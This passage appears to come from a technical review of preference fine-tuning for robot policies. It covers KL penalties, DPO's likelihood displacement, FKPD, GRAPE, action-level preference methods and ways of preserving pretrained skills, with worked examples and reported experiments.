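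If the reward measures only style, the KL penalty may be the only part of the objective that represents the task. Reducing its weight to zero would then remove the protection against losing task skill. In the Minecraft and OpenVLA experiments, by contrast, the policy was still rewarded for the task after the penalty had faded.

The penalty also interferes most with learning when a preference calls for behavior that the base policy rarely shows. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) includes a toy model in which reinforcement learning preserved old behavior well when the new target was nearby, but began to lose it as the target moved further away. Push-T is such a case, because the base policy apparently never avoided the forbidden region in testing. If it actually avoided the region in 1% of rollouts, a policy that always avoids it would have a KL divergence from the base policy of at least $\log 100$,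 or 4.6 nats, over a whole rollout. A penalty strong enough to prevent that much change would also prevent the robot from learning the preference.

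## Training directly on preference pairs

DPO has the same theoretical optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it can make both the preferred and the rejected behavior less likely, while the robot does more of something that nobody demonstrated or compared.

### Where the base policy enters

Rearranging the exact solution, as before, turns the difference between the two rewards in a pair into β times the gap

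$$g = \log \frac{\pi(\tau_w)}{\pi(\tau_l)} - \log \frac{\pi_0(\tau_w)}{\pi_0(\tau_l)},$$

which measures how much more the new policy favors the preferred behavior $\tau_w$ over the rejected behavior $\tau_l$ than the base policy did. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta g)$, and Rafailov and colleagues give its gradient:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta g)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(\tau_w) - \nabla \log \pi(\tau_l)\big].$$

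The bracket sets the direction of the update and contains only the current policy. The base policy appears only in the weight $\sigma(-\beta g)$, which starts at 50% for every pair and shrinks as the gap $g$ widens. At β = 1 and a gap of 3, the weight is 5%.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two behaviors' probabilities, so $g$ stays the same if both become ten times less likely. The match with KL-penalized reinforcement learning holds only if the data determine the gap between every two behaviors the policy could produce, which a fixed set of pairs never does.

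### How both behaviors lose probability

Suppose the cup robot can turn its wrist by 10°, 20° or 60° before letting go. The owner prefers 20° to 10°, and nobody has compared 60° with anything. The table shows two ways to fit that one preference, with β = 1.

| Policy | 10° (rejected) | 20° (preferred) | 60° (not compared) | DPO loss | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
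| Base policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate settings | 24% | 67% | 9% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Shared setting | 3% | 7% | 90% | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.85 |

The first network can adjust the probability of each movement separately, so it raises the preferred 20° turn and lowers the rejected 10° turn. The second has a single setting for "turn further", which multiplies a movement's probability by $e^{0.1}$ for every degree. Both policies widen the gap to exactly 1 and reach the same loss. But in the second, the preferred turn falls from 45% to 7%, because the setting boosts the 60° turn much more.

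Real networks share parameters across behaviors, so they can behave like the second case. Razin, Malladi and colleagues analyzed this effect in language models in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and called it likelihood displacement. They found that the preferred answer tends to lose more probability when the network represents the preferred and rejected answers similarly. For one-word answers, they showed that the words that gain the most probability line up with the difference between the preferred and rejected words, as the 60° turn does in the example.

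The smallest experiment trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained, which does no harm.

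The effect also appeared in a realistic setting, when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training cut the model's refusal rate on those requests from 74.4% to 33.4%.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred and rejected answers both lose probability on held-out test data as well as on the training pairs. Performance can still improve while both probabilities fall, as it did in *AIPO* (2024), which trains language models on preferences over several rounds. An engineer who sees both fall therefore has to find out what became more likely instead, which for a robot means running the policy.

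Training directly on preference pairs is likely to do more harm in robots than in language models. Pairs of rollouts are often very similar, especially when the owner cares about a detail such as a cup's handle. A small change in a grasp can also make the robot drop the cup, whereas a language model that stops writing "Yes" may write "yes" instead, which means the same thing.

### Denoising error in place of likelihood

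Diffusion policies raise a further problem for DPO. The loss needs the probability of each behavior, which has no usable formula for these policies, as explained in the last section. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, introduces a method called FKPD that addresses both this problem and the falling probabilities.

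FKPD starts with a diffusion policy trained to imitate a dataset without preference labels. It then trains on pairs of segments, each 64 steps long. To score a segment $\tau$, it adds a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$ to the recorded actions, asks the network to predict that noise, and measures the squared error:

$$e(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\tau + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\big)\big\|^2.$$

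Here $t$ is the denoising step and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original action remains at that step. A low error in reconstructing a segment usually means that the policy is likely to produce similar segments, because lowering this error in ordinary diffusion training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

DPO needs the difference between two log-likelihoods, and subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on that difference. Shan and colleagues therefore add an approximation, replacing the policy's own denoising path with the path created by adding noise to the recorded actions. They argue that the two paths are close because the base policy has trained to convergence and the restraint keeps the new policy near it. This makes the approximation least reliable when the new policy has drifted far from the base policy.

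### The forward-KL term as imitation

The restraint in FKPD is the forward KL divergence from the base policy, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\log \pi_0(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\log \pi(\tau)].$$

The first part is constant, because training doesn't change the base policy. The second depends on how much probability the fine-tuned policy gives to behavior that the base policy produces. Since the base policy learned to imitate the original dataset, Shan and colleagues use segments from that dataset instead of sampling new ones. Minimizing the divergence then means maximizing the likelihood of the original data, as in imitation training. In a diffusion policy, the term also uses the same denoising error.

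With $e_D$ for the average error on the original dataset, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\rho\,\big[e(\tau_w) - e(\tau_l) + \mu\, e_D\big]\Big),$$

where ρ sets how sharply the loss responds and μ sets the weight of the imitation term. There is no $\pi_0$ in it. FKPD derives its preference term from an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to the base policy, so imitation is the only restraint.

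A short calculation shows why this restraint works. The compared segments are a random sample of the original data, so $e_D$ should lie about midway between the average errors on preferred and rejected segments. Substituting that midpoint turns the bracket into

$$\Big(1 + \frac{\mu}{2}\Big)\, e(\tau_w) - \Big(1 - \frac{\mu}{2}\Big)\, e(\tau_l).$$

With μ at 0, training can widen the gap by raising both errors, as long as the error on rejected segments rises faster. At μ = 1, the setting for five of the six manipulation tasks, the pull toward preferred segments is three times as strong as the push away from rejected ones. At μ = 2, the setting for the locomotion tasks, the push roughly cancels, so training is close to imitating the preferred segments, with extra weight on pairs the policy gets wrong. The cancellation isn't exact because that weight varies from pair to pair.

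With the imitation term inside the logarithm, both it and the preference term weaken once the policy has fitted a pair well, because the weight on the whole bracket shrinks. Imitation would have continued at full strength if the term had stayed outside. Shan and colleagues say they moved it inside only to make μ easier to tune.

The term also keeps the policy close to the behavior in the data, which may differ from what the base policy can do. In the manipulation tasks, the data came from an agent that succeeded about half the time, so the term trains the policy to keep imitating failed attempts. Calculating the term requires the original data, which an engineer who downloads a VLA without its training set doesn't have, although rollouts sampled from the base policy could replace it.

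### What happened without the restraint

Shan and colleagues compared three versions of their method on three manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and three simulated walking and running tasks. One used the forward-KL term, one used a DPO loss derived from reverse KL, and one had neither. The table gives the relative change in success rate for the manipulation tasks, and in average return for the walking and running tasks, from the start of preference training to the end.

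| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40.0% | +21.7% | −42.1% |
| Drawer Open | +47.2% | +6.9% | −73.7% |
| Button Press | +58.6% | +60.9% | −100.0% |
| Walker2d | +75.4% | −88.7% | −95.1% |
| Hopper | +64.8% | −33.9% | −98.4% |
| HalfCheetah | +14.9% | −45.3% | −100.6% |

These percentages are relative to the starting success rate, so they look large where that rate was low. FKPD's final success rates in the main experiments were 91% for Drawer Open and 33% for Button Press. If the ablation reached the same rates, the policies started at about 62% and 21%. The 58.6% gain in Button Press would then be only 12 percentage points, and Drawer Open would have ended near 66% with reverse KL and near 16% with neither forward nor reverse KL.

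Each result averages three training runs. In Button Press, the difference between forward and reverse KL is much smaller than the uncertainty, which is about 21 points on each figure. In the locomotion tasks, the difference is far too large for the uncertainty to matter, except perhaps in HalfCheetah, where the reverse-KL figure has an uncertainty of 54 points.

The training curves for Drawer Open and Walker2d point to the fault described above. All three versions learned to give preferred segments a lower denoising error than rejected ones, but the errors on both kinds of segment rose sharply without a restraint, noticeably with reverse KL, and hardly at all with forward KL.

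This is over-optimization in the sense used here, since the fit to the preferences improved while task performance collapsed. It is also skill loss, because the base policy could do these tasks. Bad labels can't explain much of the collapse, because a trained agent had ranked the segments by how well they served the task, and FKPD improved performance using the same labels.

These scripted labels also limit what the experiment can show about people's preferences. The labels ranked task quality, so following them was nearly the same goal as keeping the skill. Preferences from an owner who cares only about handles wouldn't help the policy keep its skill in this way. Each policy learned one simulated task from state measurements rather than camera images, and the ablation didn't measure success on any other task.

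The results also depend on tuning. In Door Open, success was 84.3% at μ = 1, 77.7% at 0.75 and 76.7% at 1.25, and the runs at 0.75 varied widely. The paper lists settings for each task for FKPD but not for the reverse-KL version, so better tuning of the reverse-KL version might have narrowed the difference between the two.

### Is the reverse-KL term only a bias?

Shan and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the reverse-KL version to its base-policy term, which contains nothing trainable. They say it acts more like a bias inside the sigmoid than a control on the policy. The gradient at the start of this section supports the literal claim that the term acts as a bias. For each pair, the base policy contributes a fixed number that changes the size of the update but not its direction.

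That number still affects how much each pair influences training and when that influence fades. If β = 1 and the preferred behavior in a pair is ten times rarer than the rejected one under the base policy, the pair's starting weight is 50% with the base-policy term and 91% without it. Without the term, the weight stays above 50% until the preferred behavior becomes the more common of the two. If the preferred behavior is already ten times more common, the weight without the term is only 9%. In Drawer Open, the policy's success rose slightly with the term and fell by about three-quarters without it.

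The term can't detect that both probabilities are falling. The two trained policies in the wrist example have the same gap, so the base policy gives them the same weight.

Reverse KL separates the good wrist policy from the bad one when it is calculated over everything the policy does, at 0.10 nats for the good policy and 1.76 for the bad one. Forward KL separates them just as clearly. The DPO loss on fixed pairs calculates neither divergence, so the ablation compares imitation of a whole dataset with an offset taken from labeled pairs. Its result may have little to do with the direction of the KL divergence, and it doesn't show that reverse KL is the wrong one to use.

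A fairer test of KL direction would add a reverse KL term, estimated from the new policy's own samples, to the preference loss. The ablation also lacks a version that uses both the base-policy offset and the imitation term, which is the usual combination in language models.

### The supervised term in language models

Language-model researchers encountered the same problem and often add a supervised term, the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer, to the DPO loss. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) tested this on grade-school mathematics problems. With plain DPO, the probability of the preferred solutions fell during training, especially when the model had first been trained to imitate them. With the added term, that probability rose, while the probability of rejected solutions fell.

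Other versions apply the restraint more selectively. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Smaug, which adds a factor to keep likelihoods high when the two answers differ by only a few edits.

The language-model term imitates only preferred answers, whereas FKPD imitates the whole dataset. In the invented cup example, the cup fell over in 10 of the 25 base rollouts with an outward handle. If the owner always prefers an outward handle, imitating the preferred rollouts pulls the share of fallen cups toward 40%, while imitating all the base rollouts pulls it toward 20%, the rate before fine-tuning. When the labels cover only style, it is therefore better to use FKPD's version, or a supervised term restricted to preferred rollouts that also succeeded.

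Filtering the preference pairs can work better than adding a supervised term. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct answers raised refusals further. They measured distinctness from the network's internal representations, which takes one pass over the data. For a robot, though, the same filter might remove the most useful pairs, because two rollouts that differ only in the handle isolate exactly what the owner wants.

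### Whole rollouts and fresh comparisons in GRAPE

Most VLA methods have kept the base policy as a term in the loss. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) apply DPO to OpenVLA using whole rollouts, which they call trajectory-wise preference optimization. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so the loss compares two sums for each pair.

Because the loss sums over all the tokens in a rollout, small changes to each action can sharply reduce a pair's weight. At seven tokens per action, a rollout of 73 actions, about the average length in their simulator, has 511 tokens. If training makes every token in the preferred rollout 0.5% more probable and every token in the rejected rollout 0.5% less probable, the gap between the summed log-probability changes is 5.1. At β = 1, this lowers the pair's weight from 50% to 0.6%. But the sum doesn't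 identify which actions made a rollout better, so clumsy movements in the preferred rollout gain probability along with the good ones.

GRAPE repeatedly collects rollouts, ranks them and trains on pairs from the top and bottom of the ranking. The ranking combines task success, penalties for behavior such as collisions, and the rollout's likelihood under the current policy. Collecting new rollouts each round gives some protection against the fault in the wrist example. After one round, 90% of new rollouts would contain the 60° turn, so the next round of ranking and training could make the turn less likely. FKPD can't make this correction because its set of pairs is fixed.

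GRAPE averaged 50.3% success across 30 tasks on a physical robot, compared with 32.3% for the base policy and 39.3% for DPO on single steps. Most of these tests varied the objects, backgrounds, actions or instructions, so the gain extended to unfamiliar conditions. But Zhang and colleagues don't report retesting OpenVLA on its original pretraining tasks, and good generalization from the fine-tuning tasks doesn't rule out skill loss on other tasks.

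In simulation, removing success from the ranking cut average success from 43.1% to 34.4%. With success included, a version trained to avoid collisions lowered the collision rate from 66.5% to 46.0% and still raised success from 27.5% to 37.0%. The version trained purely for task completion reached 42.5% success, so training for collision avoidance produced a smaller gain in success but did not damage the original skill.

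A version trained for speed needed fewer steps and succeeded more often on the physical robot, but its collision rate rose from 53.3% to 58.5%. This increase may be due to chance. If it is real, a check in simulation would have missed it, because the simulated version had fewer collisions than its base policy.

### Good and bad actions without pairs

Pairs are hard to collect on a real robot because it can't return to exactly the same situation and try something else. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead label single actions as desirable or undesirable in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. A person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. The ten actions before the takeover count as undesirable, and all others, including the person's corrections, count as desirable.

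For each action $a$ after observation $o$, the method computes $r = \log \pi(a \mid o) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Training then raises

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(r - z_0) & \text{if the action is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{if it is undesirable,} \end{cases}$$

with $z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ and adjustable weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. The form comes from KTO, a language-model method that learns from single good or bad examples.

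Labeling actions separately as desirable or undesirable avoids a problem with DPO, whose loss doesn't change if both actions in a pair become ten times less likely. With separate labels, that change lowers the desirable action's score. The KL term is a weaker safeguard than it appears because it doesn't consistently penalize leaving the reference policy. It sets a threshold, and a larger divergence lowers the score of desirable actions but raises that of undesirable ones.

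The weights address the problem, noted in the last section, that action-token probabilities ignore physical distance. Xia and colleagues convert the predicted tokens back into a movement and measure how far it is from the recorded one. A desirable action gets more weight when the predicted movement is far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight when the predicted movement is close to it.

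Half of every training batch consists of actions from expert demonstrations, which work much like an imitation term. Any skill the method preserves may come as much from those demonstrations as from the reference policy.

### What a moving reference does to total drift

Xia and colleagues train in rounds and make the current policy the new reference at the start of each round. GRAPE also trains in rounds, but its reference is the supervised OpenVLA policy, and the published procedure has no step that replaces it.

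Resetting the reference weakens the restraint with every round. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches the exact solution, the policy after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\, \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{n r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

A single round with β divided by $n$ would give the same policy. The next table applies the formula to the cup robot, with a reward of 1 for an outward handle and β = 1 in every round.

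| Round | Handle outward | Cup standing | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 80% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 48% | 74% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 71% | 68% | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 87% | 63% | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 95% | 61% | 0.03 | 1.12 |

The policy has moved 1.12 nats from the base policy, more than three times the sum of its divergences from the current reference in each round. Those divergences shrink each round, so an engineer who logs only them might conclude that training was settling down. With a fixed reference, repeating the training would leave the optimum at the first row after the start, with 74% of cups standing.

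The total divergence depends on whether successive rounds shift the policy in the same direction. For normally distributed actions, KL grows with the square of the shift, so ten equal shifts in one direction produce 100 times the divergence of a single round, while ten in unrelated directions produce ten times on average. A consistent error in the preference signal is the worst case because it pushes the policy the same way every round.

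There is still a good case for a moving reference, because people correct the current policy's failures in each round, and a fixed reference would keep penalizing justified corrections from earlier rounds. When Xia and colleagues updated a policy after every 20 rollouts, success kept improving and people had to intervene less often. They don't report divergence from the original policy or success on other tasks over those rounds, so we can't tell how much drift the resets allowed.

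### Success on the original scenes

Xia and colleagues measured how much skill OpenVLA retained after they adapted it to altered scenes. They moved an object's starting position in one simulated task, changed the background in another and changed the texture of the blocks in a third. For each task, they fine-tuned the policy on 20 rollouts with human corrections and 20 demonstrations from the original scene, then tested it on both the original and altered scenes. The table gives average success over the three tasks.

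| Method | Altered scenes | Original scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| Imitation of all the data | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Imitation weighted toward corrections | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| DPO | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| Trajectory-wise preference optimization | 19.3% | 35.3% |
| KTO | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 28.0% | 45.3% |

Both imitation methods lost skill on the original scenes even though half of their rollouts came from those scenes. Xia and colleagues attribute the smaller losses under DPO and its trajectory-wise version to the reference policy. Their own method improved average success, but most of the gain came from one stacking task, where success rose from 46% to 62%. Success on the three-piece assembly task fell from 44% to 40%.

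Each average comes from 150 trials, 50 per task, so chance could explain differences of up to about 11 points. On the original scenes, the only change from the base policy larger than that is the drop under weighted imitation, and it is only slightly larger. The ranking of the methods is plausible but not established.

The DPO result is weak evidence of how DPO would perform with real comparisons, because Xia and colleagues made the rejected actions by adding random noise to the base policy's predictions. They attribute DPO's poor performance to the lack of real errors. If the rejected actions were close to the preferred ones, training could also have lowered the probability of both, as happens with similar answers in language models, but the paper doesn't report those probabilities.

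Trajectory-wise training also gave mixed results on the tasks it was meant to improve. With a different VLA, π0-FAST, it lowered success from 68% to 48% on a coffee-making task and from 64% to 52% on stacking. On a physical insertion task with OpenVLA, it raised success from 65% to 75%. A reference policy in the loss therefore does not guarantee that a robot will keep even the skill it is being trained on. The retention test covered only familiar tasks in their original scenes, not the many other tasks a VLA learns in pretraining.

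## Protecting pretrained skills without relying on the penalty

Because a KL penalty limits useful changes along with harmful ones, engineers also protect old skills in other ways. They can restrict what training can change, keep training on old data, or put the task itself back into the objective. Which they choose depends on which skills are at risk.

### Three kinds of loss

Suppose the cup robot runs on a VLA, and its owner wants handles to point outward. Fine-tuning could make the robot drop more cups, which would make it worse at the task it is being trained on. It could also make the robot worse at manipulation tasks that never appear in the preference data, such as opening drawers. And it could damage general vision and language abilities, such as answering questions about a picture, that the VLA inherits from the vision-language model inside it.

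Evidence about one of these abilities isn't enough to judge the others. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, on robot demonstrations. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Yet a VLA they built from the same model succeeded in 55.2% of trials on four simulated manipulation tasks, and in 87.5% on the easiest, putting a spoon on a towel.

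The near-zero score may also overstate what the model lost. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 0.04% suggests the model had stopped answering in a usable form, though it may still have recognized the objects.

Losing language ability can still harm manipulation. If a robot no longer distinguishes "the white cup" from "the red cup", it will choose the wrong object more often even under a perfect reward, and an engineer could mistake these failures for over-optimization.

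### How much do VLAs forget?

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) provides the most optimistic evidence. The researchers trained models to imitate demonstrations on sequences of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. While a model learned a new task, half of its training data came from a small store of steps saved from earlier tasks, a method called experience replay. The researchers measured how far success on each earlier task had fallen since the model first learned it.

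The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, across three of the four task sets. A thousand saved steps is about a fifth of one task's data.

| Model | Parameters | 10 saved steps per task | 100 saved steps | 1,000 saved steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 3 billion | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 75 | 18 | 2 |
| Small diffusion policy | 26 million | 78 | 52 | 10 |
| Small transformer | 15 million | 71 | 46 | 26 |
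| Small vision transformer | 15 million | 60 | 49 | 19 |

The two VLAs needed far less old data than the small policies, which started without robot pretraining. But with 100 saved steps, about 2% of the old data, both VLAs lost more than ten points on average. These averages don't support the researchers' claim that VLAs often forget nothing with that much data. On the fourth and most varied set of tasks, GR00T started from a success rate of 85% and lost 53 points with the same number of saved steps.

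Without replay, both VLAs forgot heavily. On one set of tasks, π0 lost 70 points from an initial 91%, and GR00T lost 75 from 96%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, barely helped. With it, π0 lost 61 points and GR00T lost 77.

Some of the lost skill was easy to restore. When the researchers retrained π0 on a forgotten task, it regained its best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps. The small transformer needed 33% to 187%. Fast recovery is useful if the old demonstrations are available, but the robot still fails at the task until someone retrains it.

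All these measurements cover tasks that the models learned during the experiment, so they don't show whether a VLA kept the much larger set of skills from its original pretraining. Losing those skills is the more common worry in preference fine-tuning.

### What explains the different results

Replay accounts for the largest differences within a single model. GR00T's average loss fell from 75 points to 2 as the number of saved steps rose from 10 to 1,000.

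Evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget less. The LIBERO researchers trained networks with π0's design from scratch, replaying 1,000 saved steps per task, and found an average loss of 11 points for the smallest network and none for the largest. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that pretrained language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters forgot similar amounts when trained to imitate answers to science questions. Extra parameters may protect skills only up to a certain size, or only when training includes replay.

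Pretraining matters most when only a small amount of old data is kept. With 1,000 saved steps, even a full-size π0 trained from scratch forgot nothing, but its average success rate was only 66%, compared with 86% for the pretrained version. A model can score low on forgetting because it learned little, so the score is informative only alongside the success rate.

The exact form of the imitation loss made little difference. Replacing π0's usual loss with squared error changed average forgetting by less than two points. Whether a policy learns from its own behavior or from behavior produced by another source may matter much more.

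### Learning from the policy's own behavior

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and his co-authors trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation and measured forgetting on tasks that involved opening or closing drawers. For imitation, they collected ten successful rollouts from another robot policy, RT-1, at each of 100 starting positions. For reinforcement learning, OpenVLA made its own attempts and earned a reward of 1 for each success, and the training used no KL penalty.

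They trained each method at many settings and compared the best combinations of old and new skill that each achieved. As success with the can rose, the policies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their drawer skill, while those trained by imitation lost more. The robot result is shown as two trade-off curves without the underlying success rates, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The policies trained by imitation also had more to change, because they were copying a different policy's movements.

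One proposed explanation is that forgetting depends on the forward KL divergence from the base policy, measured on the new task. If so, an engineer could estimate damage to old skills without old data. The test used a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The network was then trained further on the digits alone.

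Training the network to imitate arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit, moved it far from its original answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, so the network could keep most of its original behavior. A plot of forgetting on the clothing pictures against KL on the digits put both methods on the same curve. A quadratic in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for various measures of parameter change. Imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were the correct ones closest to the network's original answers.

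The relationship was weaker in language models, where KL explained 71% of the variation. The paper limits the claim to language models and toy networks, and it leaves open why a larger divergence on one task disrupts another. The relationship therefore remains a hypothesis for robots.

In one language experiment, they compared reinforcement learning with SimPO, a preference loss like DPO but without a reference policy, using fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as imitation. Training on the model's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. Training on the model's own answers might therefore explain reinforcement learning's advantage, but learning from negative examples does not.

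This suggests that DPO on a fixed set of rollouts puts other skills at greater risk than training on fresh rollouts does. But the comparison covers only one language task, and DPO's reference policy might reduce the difference. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) argues that VLAs trained with reinforcement learning are natural continual learners.

### Steering a frozen policy

The methods that change the base policy least leave its parameters unchanged. Most of the evidence for them, and for the stronger interventions described next, comes from training on task success or demonstrations rather than on preferences.

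If a diffusion policy's sampler adds no noise after the start, the same observation and starting noise always produce the same actions. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, use this to steer a frozen policy. They train a small network to look at the scene and choose the starting noise:

$$w = f_\psi(s), \qquad a = \pi_0(s, w).$$

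Here $s$ is the scene, $w$ is the noise, $a$ is the resulting actions, and $f_\psi$ is the only part that determines how the robot's behavior changes. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow each choice. Training does not require gradients through the denoising steps or access to the base policy's weights.

Many noise vectors lead to almost the same action. Wagenmaker and colleagues exploit this by learning the value of actions, then running the frozen policy on random noise to see which action each noise vector produces. In one simulated task, this halved the number of training samples needed. Their tests on physical robots used a simpler version that learns the value of the noise directly.

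| Physical task | Base policy | Steered policy | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl (diffusion policy) | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | about 40 |
| Turn on a toaster (π0) | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 |
| Put a spoon on a plate (π0) | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 |

These runs all used a task-success reward, and they show gains only on the adapted task. The first two gains are large enough to be convincing, but the third could be chance. The base policy's other skills remain intact because an engineer can switch off the noise network for other tasks. If the network stays on for every instruction, it can still harm those skills.

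The method works only if the base policy can already produce useful behavior for some choice of noise. It is also awkward to use with large VLAs. π0 produces 50 actions of 32 numbers each, so its starting noise contains 1,600 numbers. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) explains that steering methods handle this by repeating the same noise across the whole action sequence, which differs from the independent noise the VLA received in pretraining. The paper instead searches for a single noise vector to use in every situation. This needs no extra network, but the noise can't be adjusted when the scene changes.

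Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that a frozen policy maps any noise to actions like those in its training data. This is reasonable for typical noise, but less so for noise the policy has never received. A vector of 1,600 independent standard normal values almost always has a length close to 40. A vector of length 80 would be extremely unusual, and the policy could respond to it with unusual actions. Limiting the choice of noise to typical vectors would make the argument safer.

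Over-optimization can occur even with typical noise. In the drawer experiments, a selector with only 24 noise samples steered a frozen policy toward the wrong drawer.

### Choosing among samples or adding a correction

Selecting among ordinary samples is a gentler form of steering. The base policy generates several action sequences, a critic scores them, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. *OGPO* (2026) describes a version that first steers the noise, then uses the critic to choose among the resulting actions. This version also trains the noise network to imitate choices from successful rollouts.

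The base policy might have produced each executed action sequence, but the whole rollout can become very improbable under that policy. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, choosing the best of ten samples adds 1.4 nats of KL divergence from the base policy, so doing this at 20 decisions in a row adds 28 nats. It also takes more computation, because the policy must generate ten candidates for every one it uses.

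Another option leaves the base policy frozen and adds a small correction to each action:

$$a = a_0 + c\, g_\psi(s, a_0),$$

where $a_0$ is the base policy's action, $g_\psi$ is a trained network with bounded outputs, and $c$ limits the size of the correction. This seems well suited to a preference about the angle of a handle. The limit applies to each action, though, so small corrections can add up. Ten corrections of 1 cm in the same direction could move the gripper 10 cm, as far as the next cup, unless the base policy steers it back.

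Wagenmaker and colleagues tested both approaches on π0 in two simulated tasks, using ResiP, which learns a correction, and V-GPS, which selects among sampled actions. Neither improved success much, while steering the noise raised it from about 20% to nearly 100% on one of the tasks. The frozen π0 could therefore produce successful behavior that the other two methods failed to find. Wagenmaker and colleagues developed the noise-steering method themselves, and their comparison uses task rewards. It doesn't rule out using corrections for finer preferences, especially when the base policy already does the task well.

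### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the policy's behavior through a restricted update to its weights. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the update has rank 32, training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, and an engineer can remove the update to recover the base policy.

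In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to turn a 12-billion-parameter vision-language model into a VLA. They first rewrote robot actions as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward 4.2 centimeters. The original model already assigned much higher probability to such text than to the rarely used tokens that many VLAs use for actions, so training had to change the model less. The finished VLA kept over 85% of the original model's performance on visual question answering tests.

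That result comes from imitation learning and concerns vision and language skills rather than manipulation. The original model had no robot skills to lose. The method also required another large model to relabel the demonstrations and check after each stage whether the robot had finished a subtask. The text actions covered only movement in three directions, without rotation.

LoRA did not prevent forgetting in the LIBERO experiments. The version of π0 that lost 70 points without replay used LoRA for its language and action parts, although its vision encoder was trained in full. GR00T's whole vision-language model was frozen and only its action part was trained, yet it lost 75 points. A low-rank update limits how many independent directions a change can take but not how large the change can be, since making $B$ ten times larger makes the change ten times larger at the same rank.

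To protect general vision and language ability, Yu and colleagues keep one frozen copy of the vision-language model and train another, which can use the frozen copy's internal features at every layer. With one vision-language model, this raised average success on the simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. A larger single model averaged 44.8%, so extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. However, the robot must run both copies, which takes more computation, and its manipulation skills are still in the trainable one.

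### Replaying old data

Replay allows the weights to change but keeps training the policy on its old tasks. Part of each training batch comes from old demonstrations and contributes an imitation loss. This is the same idea as the forward-KL term in preference training on fixed pairs, except that with replay the engineer can choose which tasks to include.

Protecting skills this way requires storage, extra training and access to suitable data. If the original dataset is missing, successful rollouts from the base policy can again replace it.

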